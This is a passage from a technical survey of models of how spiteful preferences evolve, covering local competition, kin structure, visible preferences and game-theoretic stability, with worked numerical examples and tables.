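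The two games give opposite results because of an assumption about growth. Defection takes over in both, and in Karev's equations a population of defectors then grows at the rate *d*(1 − β), where *d* is the payoff from mutual defection. Spite therefore slows growth if *d* is positive and slows decline if *d* is negative. Adding 3 to every payoff in the second game would reverse the outcome without changing the differences between payoffs. Karev reports that no single β wins the third game, but mutual defection has a payoff of 1 there, so β = 0 should eventually win. A sounder test would let β affect only how individuals behave and let material payoffs determine how fast they multiply.

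### Islands linked by migration

Neighbours in the models above are unrelated, but when the young rarely leave home, competition is local and many of the competitors tend to be relatives. Alger and colleagues studied local competition and kinship together in a model of infinitely many islands, each with room for *n* adults. The adults interact and earn material payoffs, which determine how many offspring they have. Each offspring migrates with probability *m*, and the young on each island then compete for the places that dead adults have left.

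In this setting λ = (1 − *m*)². An offspring stays at home with probability 1 − *m*, and a fraction 1 − *m* of the competitors it meets there were also born on the island. Relatedness, *r*, is the chance that a given neighbour belongs to the same local family line. If all adults die each period,

*r* = (1 − *m*)² / [*n* − (*n* − 1)(1 − *m*)²]

Lower migration raises both. To see which effect is stronger, Alger and colleagues calculate a "scaled relatedness" κ, the number of units of its own payoff that an individual would give up to add one unit to a neighbour's. Their expression can be rearranged as

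κ = (*r* − λ*g*) / (1 − λ*g*), with *g* = [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*

where *g* is the average relatedness within the group, counting the individual itself. With unrelated neighbours κ is −λ/(*n* − λ), and with no local competition it is simply *r*.

When all adults die each period, λ*g* equals *r* at every migration rate, and κ is zero. On islands of four with a migration rate of 0.2, relatedness is 0.31, which would make people quite generous in a population without local competition. Local competition cancels this effect entirely, so people are selfish and give no weight to each other's payoffs. Biologists call this Taylor's cancellation result.

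The cancellation fails once the life cycle changes. The table applies the paper's formulas to the same islands.

| How preferences pass on | Relatedness | Weight if neighbours were unrelated | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes; all adults die each period | 0.31 | −0.19 | 0 |
| Genes; half the adults survive | 0.42 | −0.19 | 0.10 |
| Genes; all adults die, 40% risk of war | 0.31 | +0.04 | 0.36 |
| Imitation; no child favours its parent | 0.31 | −0.25 | −0.13 |
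| Imitation; half the children copy their parent | 0.42 | −0.25 | −0.06 |

When some adults survive, neighbours become more closely related but competition does not become more local, so κ becomes positive. War has a larger effect. In the version used here, islands fight in pairs, the richer island is more likely to win, and the winners' offspring take over both, so a neighbour's wealth helps protect one's own children. On these islands, the weight on an unrelated neighbour changes from negative to positive when the risk of war passes 32 per cent.

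Only imitation produces spite on balance. Children who look for a role model at home choose only among the adults of their own island, not immigrants, so λ is 1 − *m* instead of (1 − *m*)². Relatedness is too weak to offset this extra local competition, so κ is negative whenever migration is incomplete. But the effect is small even on islands of four, and it shrinks as islands grow.

κ can be zero even when people have feelings about their neighbours. When the interaction has only small effects on fitness, Alger and colleagues divide the preferences that selection favours in pairs into three parts: one's own payoff, a Kantian concern (the payoff one would get if the other person acted the same way), and one's lead over the other. With genetic inheritance, no surviving adults and a migration rate of 0.2, the weights on these parts are in the ratio 36:32:32. The Kantian part favours restraint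 and the competitive part favours harm. The two cancel exactly, so fishers with these preferences would settle on an effort of 4, just as selfish fishers do.

This assumes that individuals cannot see each other's preferences and that everyone on an island of residents behaves alike. In *Evolution of semi-Kantian preferences in two-player assortative interactions*, Alger and Lehmann (2023) examined whether gradual evolution leads to such preferences. For pairs with hidden preferences, they found that the Kantian weight, measured in fitness terms, tends to evolve until it equals relatedness.

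### When agents choose whom to meet

People can leave the group where they were born and avoid those who have harmed them. In the simulations in *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, this favoured spite, although one would expect the reverse. The simulations used the Prisoner's Delight, with *c* added to every payoff and *b* + *c* = 1. Two "social" agents then earn 1 each. When a spiteful agent meets a social one, the spiteful agent earns *b* and the social one earns *c*. Two spiteful agents earn nothing.

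Each main run had 50 agents, half of them spiteful at the start, and lasted a million rounds. There were 200 runs for each setting. In every round each agent visited one other. It was more likely to return to those from whom it had earned well, and its memory of past earnings faded by 1 per cent a round. Occasionally an agent compared itself with one it often met, and copied the other's strategy if the other had earned a higher average payoff per meeting in the last round.

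Every population ended up entirely social or entirely spiteful, and spite won if the harm was large enough relative to its cost. Agents of both types learned to visit social agents and avoid spiteful ones. A spiteful agent therefore had few meetings, but nearly all were with social agents. Social agents had many visitors, including spiteful ones, which lowered their average payoff.

In a simplified version of the model, each agent visits one social agent at a time, and a single spiteful agent enters the population. Nobody visits the intruder, so it averages *b*. Its victim has three meetings on average, two with social agents and one with the intruder, for an average payoff of (2 + *c*)/3. The victim tends to copy the intruder if *b* is greater than this. That condition is 3*b* − *c* > 2, which holds when the victim loses more than three times as much as the intruder gives up. If all 50 agents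 instead met at random and selection compared their average payoffs, a population of only spiteful agents would be stable only if *b* was at least 49 times *c*.

The result depends on agents being able to forget. When memory faded by only 0.1 per cent a round, agents kept returning to former friends who had turned spiteful, and spite did not take over even at very high learning speeds. Spite also spread less regularly when agents copied others in proportion to their success, a rule closer to biological reproduction.

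The most important assumption is that agents copy those with the highest average payoff. When they instead copied those with the highest *total* payoff, spite died out rapidly in every population, because the social agents' extra visitors raised their totals. The mechanism is therefore more plausible for imitation, where people may notice how well someone does per encounter, than for reproduction, where every additional meeting can add offspring.

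## The view that such harm is self-interest, not spite

The example of four animals in Hamilton's small population counted only the young. The aggressor had 9 left instead of 10, out of a total of 35. Suppose the habitat has room for only 20 of them to reach adulthood. Without the attack, each family would fill five places, but the aggressor's family now fills 20 × 9/35, or about 5.14. Although the aggressor has fewer young, more of them reach adulthood, and a number of biologists argue that an act with this result is selfish.

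Foster and colleagues reviewed behaviours that other researchers had called spiteful and found a probable benefit to the actor in every one. Male western gulls that steal food from their neighbours have low reproductive success, but they lost their broods before they began stealing, so stealing did not cause those losses. The first corn earworm caterpillar in an ear of maize eats all later arrivals, even when there is enough food for several. Hamilton suggested that this habit evolved on an ancestral maize that could feed only one caterpillar.

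Lehmann, Bargum and Reuter (2006), in *An evolutionary analysis of the relationship between spite and altruism*, traced much of the confusion to researchers who count the young an animal produces instead of the young that survive competition. They criticised Gardner and West's *Spite and the scale of competition*, among other papers, for this. Patel and colleagues adopted their approach to ask whether harm that falls on others at random can ever be spite.

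### Two ways of dividing the effects

Their model sorts the population into three classes: the actor, those it harms, and those who gain because the harm reduces competition. Let −*C* be the total effect on the actor's surviving offspring, and *B*₁ and *B*₂ the total effects on the harmed and on the bystanders. The number of places is fixed, so one class can only gain what another loses:

−*C* + *B*₁ + *B*₂ = 0

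A gene for the act spreads if the sum of these effects is positive once each has been weighted by the chance that the class carries the same gene. That chance is 1 for the actor, *Q*₁ for the harmed and *Q*₂ for the bystanders. Replacing *B*₂ with *C* − *B*₁ and dividing by 1 − *Q*₂ gives Hamilton's rule:

−*C* + [(*Q*₁ − *Q*₂)/(1 − *Q*₂)] · *B*₁ > 0

The fraction in brackets is the actor's relatedness to its victims, measured relative to the bystanders. If the actor picks victims at random, victims and bystanders are equally likely to carry the gene, so relatedness is zero. The act can then spread only if −*C* is positive, meaning the actor has more surviving offspring as a result.

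Suppose one animal in a pool of five families gives up one of its young to destroy five of a randomly chosen neighbour's. This frees six places, which the five families fill in equal shares.

| | Loss from the act | Share of the freed places | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | −1 | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| Victim | −5 | +1.2 | −3.8 |
| Each of three bystanders | 0 | +1.2 | +1.2 |

When the actor is treated as its own class, its term in Hamilton's rule is the sum of its row, −1 + 6/5 = +0.2. The actor has a net gain and the relatedness term is zero, so the act is selfish.

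Hamilton's argument for small populations counts the actor among those who gain from reduced competition. The actor's own entry in the calculation is then only its loss of 1, because its share of the freed places is counted in the general pool. Its relatedness to the victim is −1/(*N* − 1), here −¼, and Hamilton's rule gives −1 + 5/4 = +0.25. The act now looks like spite, because selection seems to favour a sacrifice that harms a negatively related animal.

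Both sums are positive, and they always give the same direction of selection, because each is positive exactly when the harm exceeds *N* − 1 times the cost. They differ in size only because they are scaled differently (0.25 × 4/5 = 0.2). But when the actor is counted among the beneficiaries, the 5/4 includes the actor's own gain. Patel and colleagues conclude that earlier researchers mistook a direct benefit for a benefit through relatedness.

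This view is right if spite means a loss of lifetime offspring, since the aggressor in the example has no such loss. But the table also shows that each bystander, without taking part, gains six times as much from the attack as the aggressor does. This fits the economist Gordon Tullock's 1979 argument that reduced competition is a kind of public good.

### Harm that has to find its target

A gene that makes the actor lose offspring can spread only if *Q*₁ is smaller than *Q*₂. Patel and colleagues take this to mean that spite requires kin discrimination, the ability to direct harm at individuals less similar to the actor than the bystanders are.

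An illustration from Lehmann and colleagues shows why. Take two grey and two white adults with two young each, and room for four young to grow up. A grey adult gives up one of its young to destroy both of a white adult's. Three of the five remaining young are grey, so grey families fill an average of 2.4 of the four places, up from 2. The attacker now fills only 0.8 of a place instead of 1, so this time it does lose. The gene spreads through the other grey family, which fills 1.6 places. If the attacker struck at random, it would hit its own relative one time in three, and the greys' average share would fall from 50 per cent to about 47.

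The greys would do equally well if the attacker helped its relative instead. If it gave up one offspring so that the relative could raise five, six of the ten young would be grey, and the greys would again get 2.4 places. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that when population size is fixed, every spiteful act is also altruistic towards someone, and vice versa.

Harm that targets some individuals and spares others can be selfish rather than spiteful. In one model, the young on islands of five adults attack immigrants and spare anyone born locally. If the attacker's family loses 0.15 for each unit of harm inflicted, the result depends on how many of the young migrate. When fewer than about 19 per cent do, the attackers' parent gains surviving offspring, so the behaviour is selfish. Between 19 and 35 per cent, the parent loses surviving offspring, but related neighbours gain enough to make up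 for it, so the behaviour is spiteful. Above 35 per cent, the behaviour dies out.

Social insects provide clear cases of harm that is not self-interested, because sterile workers have no later offspring to benefit. Honeybee workers destroy eggs that other workers lay. A worker's relatedness to these nephews is 0.15, while its relatedness to the queen's sons, who take their place, is 0.25. In the red fire ant, workers with a certain gene variant kill queens that lack it. When carriers can recognise non-carriers directly, their relatedness to them can be strongly negative in a population of any size. In a simplified version of the fire ant case, Foster and colleagues calculate this relatedness as −0.25 when a fifth of the population carries the variant, and −4 when four fifths do.

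The *t* haplotype, a piece of mouse DNA, can be selfish or spiteful depending on how females mate. It damages the other sperm of the male that carries it, and so reaches 90 per cent of his offspring instead of half. *A meiotic driver alters sperm form and function in house mice* (2022) reports that it also makes his sperm worse as a whole. When they compete with another male's, they fail 87 per cent of the time. The damage benefits the haplotype if females mate with one male, but harms everyone involved if they mate with several. The haplotype disappeared from the wild population under study in less than a decade.

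### Oversized territories

Verner suggested in 1977 that spite could explain super-territories. Rothstein replied that such indiscriminate spite would spread very slowly in all but the smallest populations and could never be stable. Knowlton and Parker's letter, *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite*, showed that such spite can be stable, although the amount of spite is small in large populations.

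Patel and colleagues rebuilt the model with groups of animals linked by migration. Each animal tries to take some number of units of territory and gives up a share γ of its fecundity for each unit. What it takes reduces its groupmates' fecundity, and the next generation faces less competition for space. In a total population of *N*, they found the same stable size as Knowlton and Parker:

*z*\* = 1/(γ*N*)

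With γ = 0.05, the stable size is two units in a population of ten and 0.02 units in a population of a thousand. Migration does not affect it, because Taylor's cancellation result holds here too.

Harming groupmates brings the actor no benefit through relatedness, because they are never less related to it than outsiders are. In a fully mixed population of ten with territories at the stable size, a little more territory lowers the actor's fitness by about 0.056 per unit through reduced fecundity and raises it by the same amount through reduced competition for its offspring. Below that size the gain is greater than the loss, so animals enlarge their territories for as long as this gives them more surviving offspring.

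Male fig wasps fight over females much more fiercely as the number of males in a fig falls, which some researchers had interpreted as spite. Patel and colleagues argue that if the males do not single out non-relatives, extreme selfishness under local competition explains the pattern equally well.

### Harm to later generations

*The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite* (Mullon, Peña and Lehmann, 2024) presents a difficult case for the claim that spite needs kin discrimination. In its model, animals live in patches on a grid and can pollute or improve their patch at a loss to themselves. The pollution spreads to other patches and decays over time. Adults die after breeding, so the pollution affects only later generations and the polluter can't recover any of its loss. The animals also don't recognise one another. A polluter is truly spiteful by Patel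 and colleagues' own test, even though it harms indiscriminately.

Movement does the sorting that recognition does elsewhere. Let *G* be the number of patches, *N* the total population, and *p* the chance that a gene descending from the actor is in a given patch some generations later. The weight that selection puts on the payoff of an individual living there is

(*Gp* − 1)/(*N* − 1)

If descendants are no more likely to be in that patch than in any other, *p* is 1/*G* and the weight is zero. If they are never there, the weight is −1/(*N* − 1), which is again Hamilton's weight. Spite evolves when the pollution mostly lands away from the actor's descendants, for example when the young move one or two patches and the pollutant travels about eight. When both stay near home, selection favours improving the patch.

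Mullon and colleagues found spite in simulations with 169 patches of 50 adults, a population of 8,450. The weight on any one victim is then at most 1/8,449, but spite still evolves, partly because each unit of pollution harms everybody in the patch it reaches, and partly because the penalty to the polluter rises with the fourth power of its effort. The first bit of pollution takes almost nothing from the polluter's payoff, so any negative weight is enough to start it. With the penalties they simulated and a pollutant that lasts one generation, their formula implies that a polluter gives up at most about 0.04 per cent of its payoff. Yet when everyone pollutes that much, payoffs can fall to less than a millionth of what they would be in a clean environment. The model's population does not shrink as a result, because the number of places is fixed.

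The condition *Q*₁ < *Q*₂ still holds under this test, since the victims are less related to the actor than those who escape. However, the actor does not need to choose its victims. Patel and colleagues' conclusion about indiscriminate harm holds when the harm falls on the actor's generation and the relief reaches the actor's offspring, as in the territory model.

### Profit and the share of profit

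The three firms that each earned 900 fit the same pattern. When one raised its output, its profit fell to 875 and each rival's fell to 750, so its share of total profit rose from 33.3 to 36.8 per cent. If investors then divide a fixed 300 units of capital among the firms in proportion to profit, that firm gets about 110 units instead of 100. Its choice is spiteful if payoffs are measured in profit, because it gave up profit to harm its rivals, but self-interested if they are measured in capital.

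The biologists' argument applies to firms only to the extent that they face a similar second stage. Animals compete for a fixed number of places after they breed, so a larger share means more offspring. Firms may have no fixed sum to compete for. Investors who see profits fall across the market may take their money elsewhere, and an owner who lives on the profit has lost 25 no matter what the rivals earn.

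### What the label does not change

Krupp (2013), in *How to distinguish altruism from spite (and why we should bother)*, argues that an act should be classified by its immediate effects on the actor and recipient, leaving out the later change in competition, because adaptations are shaped for the immediate encounter. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, for example, releases some molecules that gather iron for its neighbours and others that poison them. If every effect counts, both kinds help some cells and harm others, so the classification no longer separates feeding from poisoning.

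Krupp adds that immediate and total effects have the same sign, which would make the choice between them unimportant. In the pool of five, however, the immediate effect on the actor is −1 and the total effect is +0.2. The two classifications differ in small pools, where Patel and colleagues' version better explains why the act spreads, while Krupp's shows more plainly what the act does. Usage remains mixed. *Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict* (2024) applies "spiteful" to an actor who harms someone at an immediate loss because the consequences will eventually benefit the actor, which Patel and colleagues call selfish.

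Whether the attack is called self-interest or spite, the victim loses 3.8 offspring and the attack benefits the attacker in the same sizes of pool. Nor can we infer from the name what the attacker wants. In a pool of five, an agent that cares only about its surviving offspring and an agent with a spite weight of −¼ on its rivals' payoffs will make the same attacks. If both then move to a large population with no local competition, the first will stop, because harming a neighbour no longer helps its offspring, while the second will keep giving up one unit to destroy five.

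## The view that visible spite pays by changing what rivals do

In a large population, a spiteful agent loses out if its neighbours behave the same way whatever its preferences, but they may behave differently if they can tell what it wants. On the lakes, the fisher with a spite weight of −½ earned 15.75, against 16 for the rest of the population, when its selfish neighbour did not know its preference. If the neighbour does know, it expects heavy fishing and cuts its own effort from 4 to about 3.87, because its effort now yields less. The spiteful fisher then chooses an effort of about 4.52 and earns 16.02, which is more than it would earn by being selfish.

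Economists call this a commitment effect and trace the idea to Thomas Schelling's work of 1960. A selfish fisher could not get the same result by announcing an effort of 4.52, because the neighbour would know that once it had cut back to 3.87, the selfish fisher would do best with an effort of about 4.03. The spiteful fisher's threat is credible because that fisher prefers to carry it out.

### The game and its stable weight

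Bester and Güth (1998), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, studied the effect in a game between two players whose material payoffs have the form

π(*x*, *y*) = *x*(*ky* + *m* − *x*)

Here *x* is the player's own action, *y* is the other player's, and *m* is a positive constant. The number *k* measures how the other player's action affects the player's own payoff. If *k* is negative, each player's action harms the other, and the actions are strategic substitutes. If *k* is positive, each player's action helps the other, and the actions are strategic complements. In the lakes example, *k* = −½ and *m* = 10.

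The population is very large and players meet in random pairs. Each has a weight α on the other's material payoff, and each knows the other's weight. A player with weight α chooses *x* to maximise π(*x*, *y*) + απ(*y*, *x*). The slope of this expression with respect to *x* is *ky* + *m* − 2*x* + α*ky*, and setting it to zero gives the player's best reply:

*x* = [*m* + (1 + α)*ky*] / 2

A partner with weight β replies by the same rule, with β in place of α and the actions swapped. Solving the two equations together gives the equilibrium action of the player with weight α:

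*x* = *m*[2 + (1 + α)*k*] / [4 − (1 + α)(1 + β)*k*²]

Swapping α and β gives the partner's action. Putting both actions into the material payoff gives the fitness of an agent with weight α that meets an agent with weight β:

*f*(α, β) = *m*² [2 + (1 + α)*k*] [2 + *k* − α*k* − α(1 + β)*k*²] / [4 − (1 + α)(1 + β)*k*²]²

A weight is stable if a rare mutant with any other weight earns less against the residents than they earn against each other. To find it, suppose that a mutant's weight leads it to raise its action by one small unit. This has two effects on its material payoff:

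- Its own change of action is worth *ky* + *m* − 2*x*, which equals −α*ky* because the mutant is already doing the best it can by its own preference.
- Its partner's action changes by (1 + β)*k*/2, the slope of the partner's best reply. Each unit of the partner's action is worth *kx* to the mutant.

At a stable weight the two effects cancel. Everyone then has the same weight and takes the same action, so α must equal (1 + α)*k*/2. This gives

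α = *k* / (2 − *k*)

The stable weight equals the slope of the partner's best reply. If partners cut back by a third of a unit for each extra unit a player does, the stable weight is −⅓.

Bester and Güth considered only weights from 0 to 1. When *k* is positive they found altruism, with the weight given by the formula. When *k* is negative the formula gives a negative weight, which they had excluded, so the best available weight was 0 and they concluded that selfishness was stable. Bolle pointed out this gap in a reply, *Is altruism evolutionarily stable? And envy and malevolence?* (2000). Possajennikov derived the spiteful weights with the same kind of payoff function in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* (1999). In a 2000 paper he allowed every weight, positive or negative, and dropped Bester and Güth's restriction of *k* to values between −1 and 1. A stable weight then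 exists when *k* is between −2 and 1 or above 2.

### Substitutes: the spiteful agent gains

When *k* = −1 and *m* = 12, the stable weight is −⅓. Two selfish players each choose an action of 4 and earn 16. When a mutant with a weight of −⅓ meets a selfish player, the mutant chooses 4.8 and the selfish player lowers its action to 3.6. The mutant earns 17.28 and the selfish player earns 12.96.

The mutant gains only because the selfish player retreats by 0.4 units. If the selfish player had stayed at 4, the mutant would have earned 15.36, a loss of 0.64. The retreat adds 1.92 to the mutant's payoff, which leaves a net gain of 1.28.

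This differs from the spite that small populations favour, where the aggressor lowers its own payoff. Here the mutant's payoff rises from 16 to 17.28, and the population can be infinite. The selfish player's loss of 3.04 has almost no effect on whether the mutant spreads.

The table gives the row player's earnings for three weights against two kinds of opponent.

| Player's weight | Against a selfish player | Against a player with weight −⅓ |
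|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 12.96 |
| −⅓ | 17.28 | 13.5 |
| −1 | 18 | 12 |

A mutant with a weight of −1, which cares only about its lead, does even better among selfish players. It chooses 6, and its opponent cuts back to 3. But the advantage of spite shrinks as spite spreads, because spiteful opponents cut back less. For each unit the mutant adds, a selfish opponent cuts back by half a unit, an opponent with weight −⅓ by a third of a unit, and an opponent with weight −1 not at all. Among players with weight −⅓, the mutant with weight −1 earns 12 while the residents earn 13.5 from each other, so it dies out.

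The table also shows that a weight of −⅓ earns more than selfishness against either opponent. Selection therefore moves the population from selfishness to spite, although everyone's earnings fall from 16 to 13.5. Once all players are spiteful, each chooses 4.5 and can no longer exploit a timid opponent. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (Milchtaich, 2012) examines the effect of a weight that everyone shares. In symmetric games with stable equilibrium strategies, a gradual increase in spite lowers the total payoff or leaves it unchanged. If the strategies are unstable, it can raise the total payoff.

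### Complements: the altruist gains

With *k* = 0.5 and *m* = 12, the stable weight is +⅓, so altruism evolves instead of spite. Two selfish players each choose 8 and earn 64. When an altruistic mutant with a weight of ⅓ meets a selfish player, the mutant chooses about 8.73. This makes a higher action more profitable for the selfish player, which chooses about 8.18. The mutant earns 64.26, slightly more than the 64 that selfish players earn against each other, and its partner earns 66.94. When everyone is altruistic, each chooses 9 and earns 67.5.

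The altruist does worse than its partner but still spreads, because nearly all its competitors are in other pairs. It doesn't need to meet other altruists, and when altruists are rare in a large population, it almost never does.

Here, a spiteful mutant with a weight of −⅓ harms its partner by doing less, and the partner also does less. The mutant earns 62.88 and its partner 61.25. Although the mutant earns more than its partner, both earn less than 64, so its preference dies out in a large population.

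### Where the formula fails or changes sign

When everyone has the stable weight, each player earns *m*²(4 − *k*²) / [16(1 − *k*)]. If *k* is below −2, this payoff is negative, and a mutant that did nothing would earn more. If *k* is between 1 and 2, players encourage each other so strongly that a slightly more altruistic player always earns more, and actions grow without limit before the weight settles.

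When *k* is above 2, the formula gives a strongly negative weight even though the actions are complements. With *k* = 3 and *m* = 12, the stable weight is −3. Two selfish players would never settle in this game, because each would respond to a one-unit increase by the other with a 1.5-unit increase of its own. A player with a weight of −3 instead does less when its partner does more. The partner's increase makes the player's own extra effort more rewarding, but it also makes that effort more beneficial to the partner, and the player minds the partner's benefit three times as much as it values its own. The two settle on an action of 1.5, and each earns 22.5.

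The actions in this game are complements in material payoffs, but among players this spiteful they work as substitutes. Possajennikov describes substitutability and complementarity as depending on the stable preferences. The slope of a player's best reply is (1 + α)*k*/2, which is −3 here and still equals the stable weight.

This result is much more fragile than the ones for *k* between −2 and 1. Suppose actions can't fall below zero, as is natural for effort or output. A selfish newcomer can then choose 6, and a resident with a weight of −3 will choose 0 rather than help the newcomer. The newcomer earns 36, while residents earn 22.5 from each other. Small mutations also would not take a selfish population to a weight of −3, because selection favours less spite when players have weights between −1 and 0.

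### Almost any bias can pay

Preferences can depart from material self-interest in many ways besides spite. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2003), in *What to Maximize if You Must*, ask whether selection would remove such departures in general. They add to a player's material payoff a "disposition", which can be any smooth function of the two players' actions multiplied by an intensity. Spite, altruism, overconfidence and a concern for status all fit this form.

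Their argument compares the same two effects as in the example of the three firms. A small move away from a selfish Nash equilibrium barely lowers a player's own payoff, but the opponent's reaction usually changes that payoff in proportion to the size of the move. In the game with *k* = −1, a mutant with a weight of −0.01 loses about 0.0007 by changing its own action and gains about 0.054 from its opponent's retreat, some 75 times as much.

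Heifetz and colleagues prove that for almost every game and almost every kind of disposition, some degree of it earns its holder more than selfishness does. A population in which better-earning types increase their share therefore won't converge on selfishness. The theorem doesn't establish whether altruism or spite is favored, and if a little altruism helps, a little spite will normally hurt. The proof also depends on players being able to adjust their actions by small amounts. When they choose between a few fixed options, a slight disposition may not change anyone's choice.

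Overconfidence is their main example. Each player acts as though *m* were larger than it is, and the stable size of the error is *k*²*m* / (4 − 2*k* − *k*²). This is positive whether *k* is positive or negative, because an overconfident player always does more, which leads its opponent to do less of something harmful if actions are substitutes, and its partner to do more of something helpful if they are complements. Spite makes a player do more only when its action harms the other player, so it can pay in the first case but not the second.

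Firms can choose their biases. The game with *k* = −1 and *m* = 12 also describes a market in which two firms each have a unit cost of 8 and the price is 20 minus total output. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd showed in 1987 that an owner gains by paying the manager partly for sales. A manager paid this way acts as though costs were lower than they are, which amounts to overconfidence. Alger and Weibull compare this work with the evolution of preferences.

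The stable contract in this market puts a weight of 0.7 on profit and 0.3 on sales. If one owner offers it to its manager and the rival firm maximises profit, the owner earns 17.92 instead of 16, and the rival earns 10.24. If both owners offer it, each earns 11.52. Two spiteful players each earn more, 13.5, because a manager who wants sales still cuts output as readily as a selfish one when the rival expands, so there is more to gain from being aggressive. The contracts work only if the rival firm knows about them.

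### Which games favour spite

Alger and Weibull (2012), in *A generalization of Hamilton's rules*, found how selection acts on the weight a player puts on the other's payoff. They considered two-player games in which each pair of weights leads to a single equilibrium and each player's action affects the other. In a very large population where players meet at random, any stable weight is negative if the actions are substitutes, positive if they are complements, and zero if neither player's action changes the value of the other's action.

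The Prisoner's Delight is an example of the last case. A selfish partner there never gives up any of its own payoff to do harm, whatever it expects the other player to do. A spiteful player therefore gains nothing from being feared, and its spite only lowers its own payoff.

Alger and Weibull speculate about what the rule would mean for early human societies. Hunting big game takes teamwork, and one hunter's effort makes another's more useful. Gathering scarce food is more like fishing from a shared lake. Selection could therefore have sustained more altruism among people who lived mainly by hunting than among those who lived mainly by gathering. Alger and Weibull offer no data for this conjecture.

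The rule extends to populations in which meetings are not random. Let σ be the difference between a resident's chance of meeting a resident and a mutant's chance of doing so. It is ½ for full siblings and 0 for random meetings in an infinite population. Let ρ be the slope of the other player's best reply. Their condition for a stable weight can be rearranged as

α = (σ + ρ) / (1 + σρ)

If the other player doesn't react, ρ is zero and the weight is σ, as in Hamilton's rule for relatives. If the other player does react, relatives can be less generous than that rule implies. For full siblings in the game with *k* = −1, σ is ½ and the slope of a selfish sibling's best reply is −½. The two cancel, so siblings who know each other's attitudes end up selfish.

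The same formula covers both visible spite and the spite of small pools. Alger and Weibull's *Evolutionary Stability, Cooperation, and Hamilton's Rule* gives σ as −1/(*N* − 1) for random meetings in a pool of *N*, because a mutant cannot meet itself. The weight then equals Schaffer's if opponents cannot see it, and is larger if they can and the actions are substitutes. The table applies this to the game with *k* = −1 and *m* = 12.

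| Pool size *N* | Weight if opponents can't see it | What each player earns | Weight if opponents can see it | What each player earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.25 | 14.28 | −0.48 | 11.80 |
| 10 | −0.11 | 15.34 | −0.40 | 12.80 |
| 100 | −0.01 | 15.95 | −0.34 | 13.44 |
| unlimited | 0 | 16 | −0.33 | 13.5 |

In a pool of 100, almost all the spite comes from visibility and very little from pool size. Visibility makes no difference in a pool of two, because each player's only competitor is its opponent, so selection favors only a larger lead over that opponent.

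When actions are complements, the two effects oppose each other. With *k* = 0.5, the slope of a selfish partner's best reply is ¼. In a pool of five, σ is −¼, so the two effects cancel and selfishness is stable. Selection favours spite in smaller pools and altruism in larger ones.

### Beating the others in the same game

Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1997), in *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, ask which of two kinds of player earns more in a symmetric game where everyone knows who is who. One kind cares only about its own payoff, and the other also cares about how its payoff compares with the group's average.

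They show that one such competitive player among selfish ones earns more than the others whenever actions are complements and its action differs from theirs. The argument is easiest with two players. Suppose that the selfish player chooses *a*, the competitive player chooses *b*, and the selfish player earns more. Since *a* is the selfish player's best reply to *b*, *a* earns at least as much as *b* against *b*. Complements reward players for matching each other, so *a* must earn strictly more than *b* against *a*. The competitive player would therefore gain by copying its opponent, which would raise its own payoff and make the two payoffs equal, so the players cannot have been in equilibrium.

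For substitutes, the result needs two further conditions: more of one player's action must always hurt the others or always help them, and selfish players must have only one equilibrium. Hawk–Dove games fail the second condition. In one of their examples, two players earn 10 each if both yield and 1 each if both fight. If only one fights, the fighter earns 15 and the other earns 5. The selfish player may fight while the competitive one yields, because fighting back would make their payoffs equal but leave the competitive player with 1 instead of 5.

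This advantage is over the other players in the same game, which doesn't always help a preference to spread. In the game with *k* = 0.5, the spiteful mutant earned 62.88, more than its opponent's 61.25 but less than the 64 everyone else earned. Koçkesen and colleagues apply their result to a finite population whose members all play together, so a player's opponents are its only competitors. In a large population of separate pairs, a spiteful player can earn more than both its opponent and the rest of the population only if the players' actions are substitutes. In the game with *k* = −1, it earned 17.28, compared with 12.96 for its opponent and 16 for the population.

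One of their examples shows that being known to care about rank can also harm a player. Two players each choose among three actions, and the game has three equilibria when both are selfish. In the best one for the second player, that player earns 3 and its opponent earns 2. If the second player becomes competitive, this equilibrium disappears, because that player would rather take 2 and leave its opponent with nothing, and the opponent knows this. The equilibrium in which both earn 1 also disappears. In the one that remains, the competitive player earns 2 and its selfish opponent earns 3.

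## The view that selection usually removes spite

Spite gives a player an advantage when rivals can see it and respond with a best reply, the only possible preferences are weights on the other player's payoff, and players meet at random. When economists drop any of these assumptions, spite usually loses some or all of its advantage. The game with *k* = −1 and *m* = 12 shows how, because two selfish players choose 4 and earn 16 each, while two players with the stable weight of −⅓ choose 4.5 and earn 13.5 each.

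### Hidden preferences

Suppose everyone in a very large population has a weight of −⅓ and one selfish mutant appears. If its opponents recognise it, they compete more aggressively and it earns only 12.96. If they can't tell it apart, they still choose 4.5. The mutant's best reply is 3.75, which earns it 14.06, so selfishness spreads.

The same reasoning works in other games. Residents who cannot see a newcomer's preference treat it as one of themselves. Some mutant will then earn more than they do, unless their usual action is already the best reply to itself in material terms. Possajennikov found that only selfish preferences are stable in his version of the game when players do not know each other's preferences. According to Herold and Kuzmics's *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability* (2009), Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya reached a slightly weaker conclusion in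 2001, that the population plays as if everyone were selfish. Preferences can still vary, as long as they don't change what people do.

Partial visibility does not fully answer this, because agents can fake spite. Alger and Weibull ask whether an agent that gains from looking spiteful would gain even more if it also served its own interest. In this game it would. If a selfish player passes for one with a weight of −⅓, its opponent reduces its choice to 3.6. The selfish player can then choose 4.2 and earn 17.64, while a truly spiteful player would choose 4.8 and earn 17.28. One possible defence is that some signals, such as uncontrollable anger, are hard to fake.

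Small pools favour spite even when rivals cannot observe preferences. A hidden preference affects payoffs only through the mutant's action. Selection favours the mutant if that action earns it more than the residents earn on average. This comparison is Schaffer's condition, so the weight of −1/(*N* − 1) remains. Hiding preferences removes only the part of spite that works by making rivals retreat.

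The weight stays the same even if residents change their own action slightly because they know that a mutant is among them. For small changes, the mutant's lead over the residents depends only on the gap between its action and theirs, and at this weight a small gap in either direction gives it no lead.

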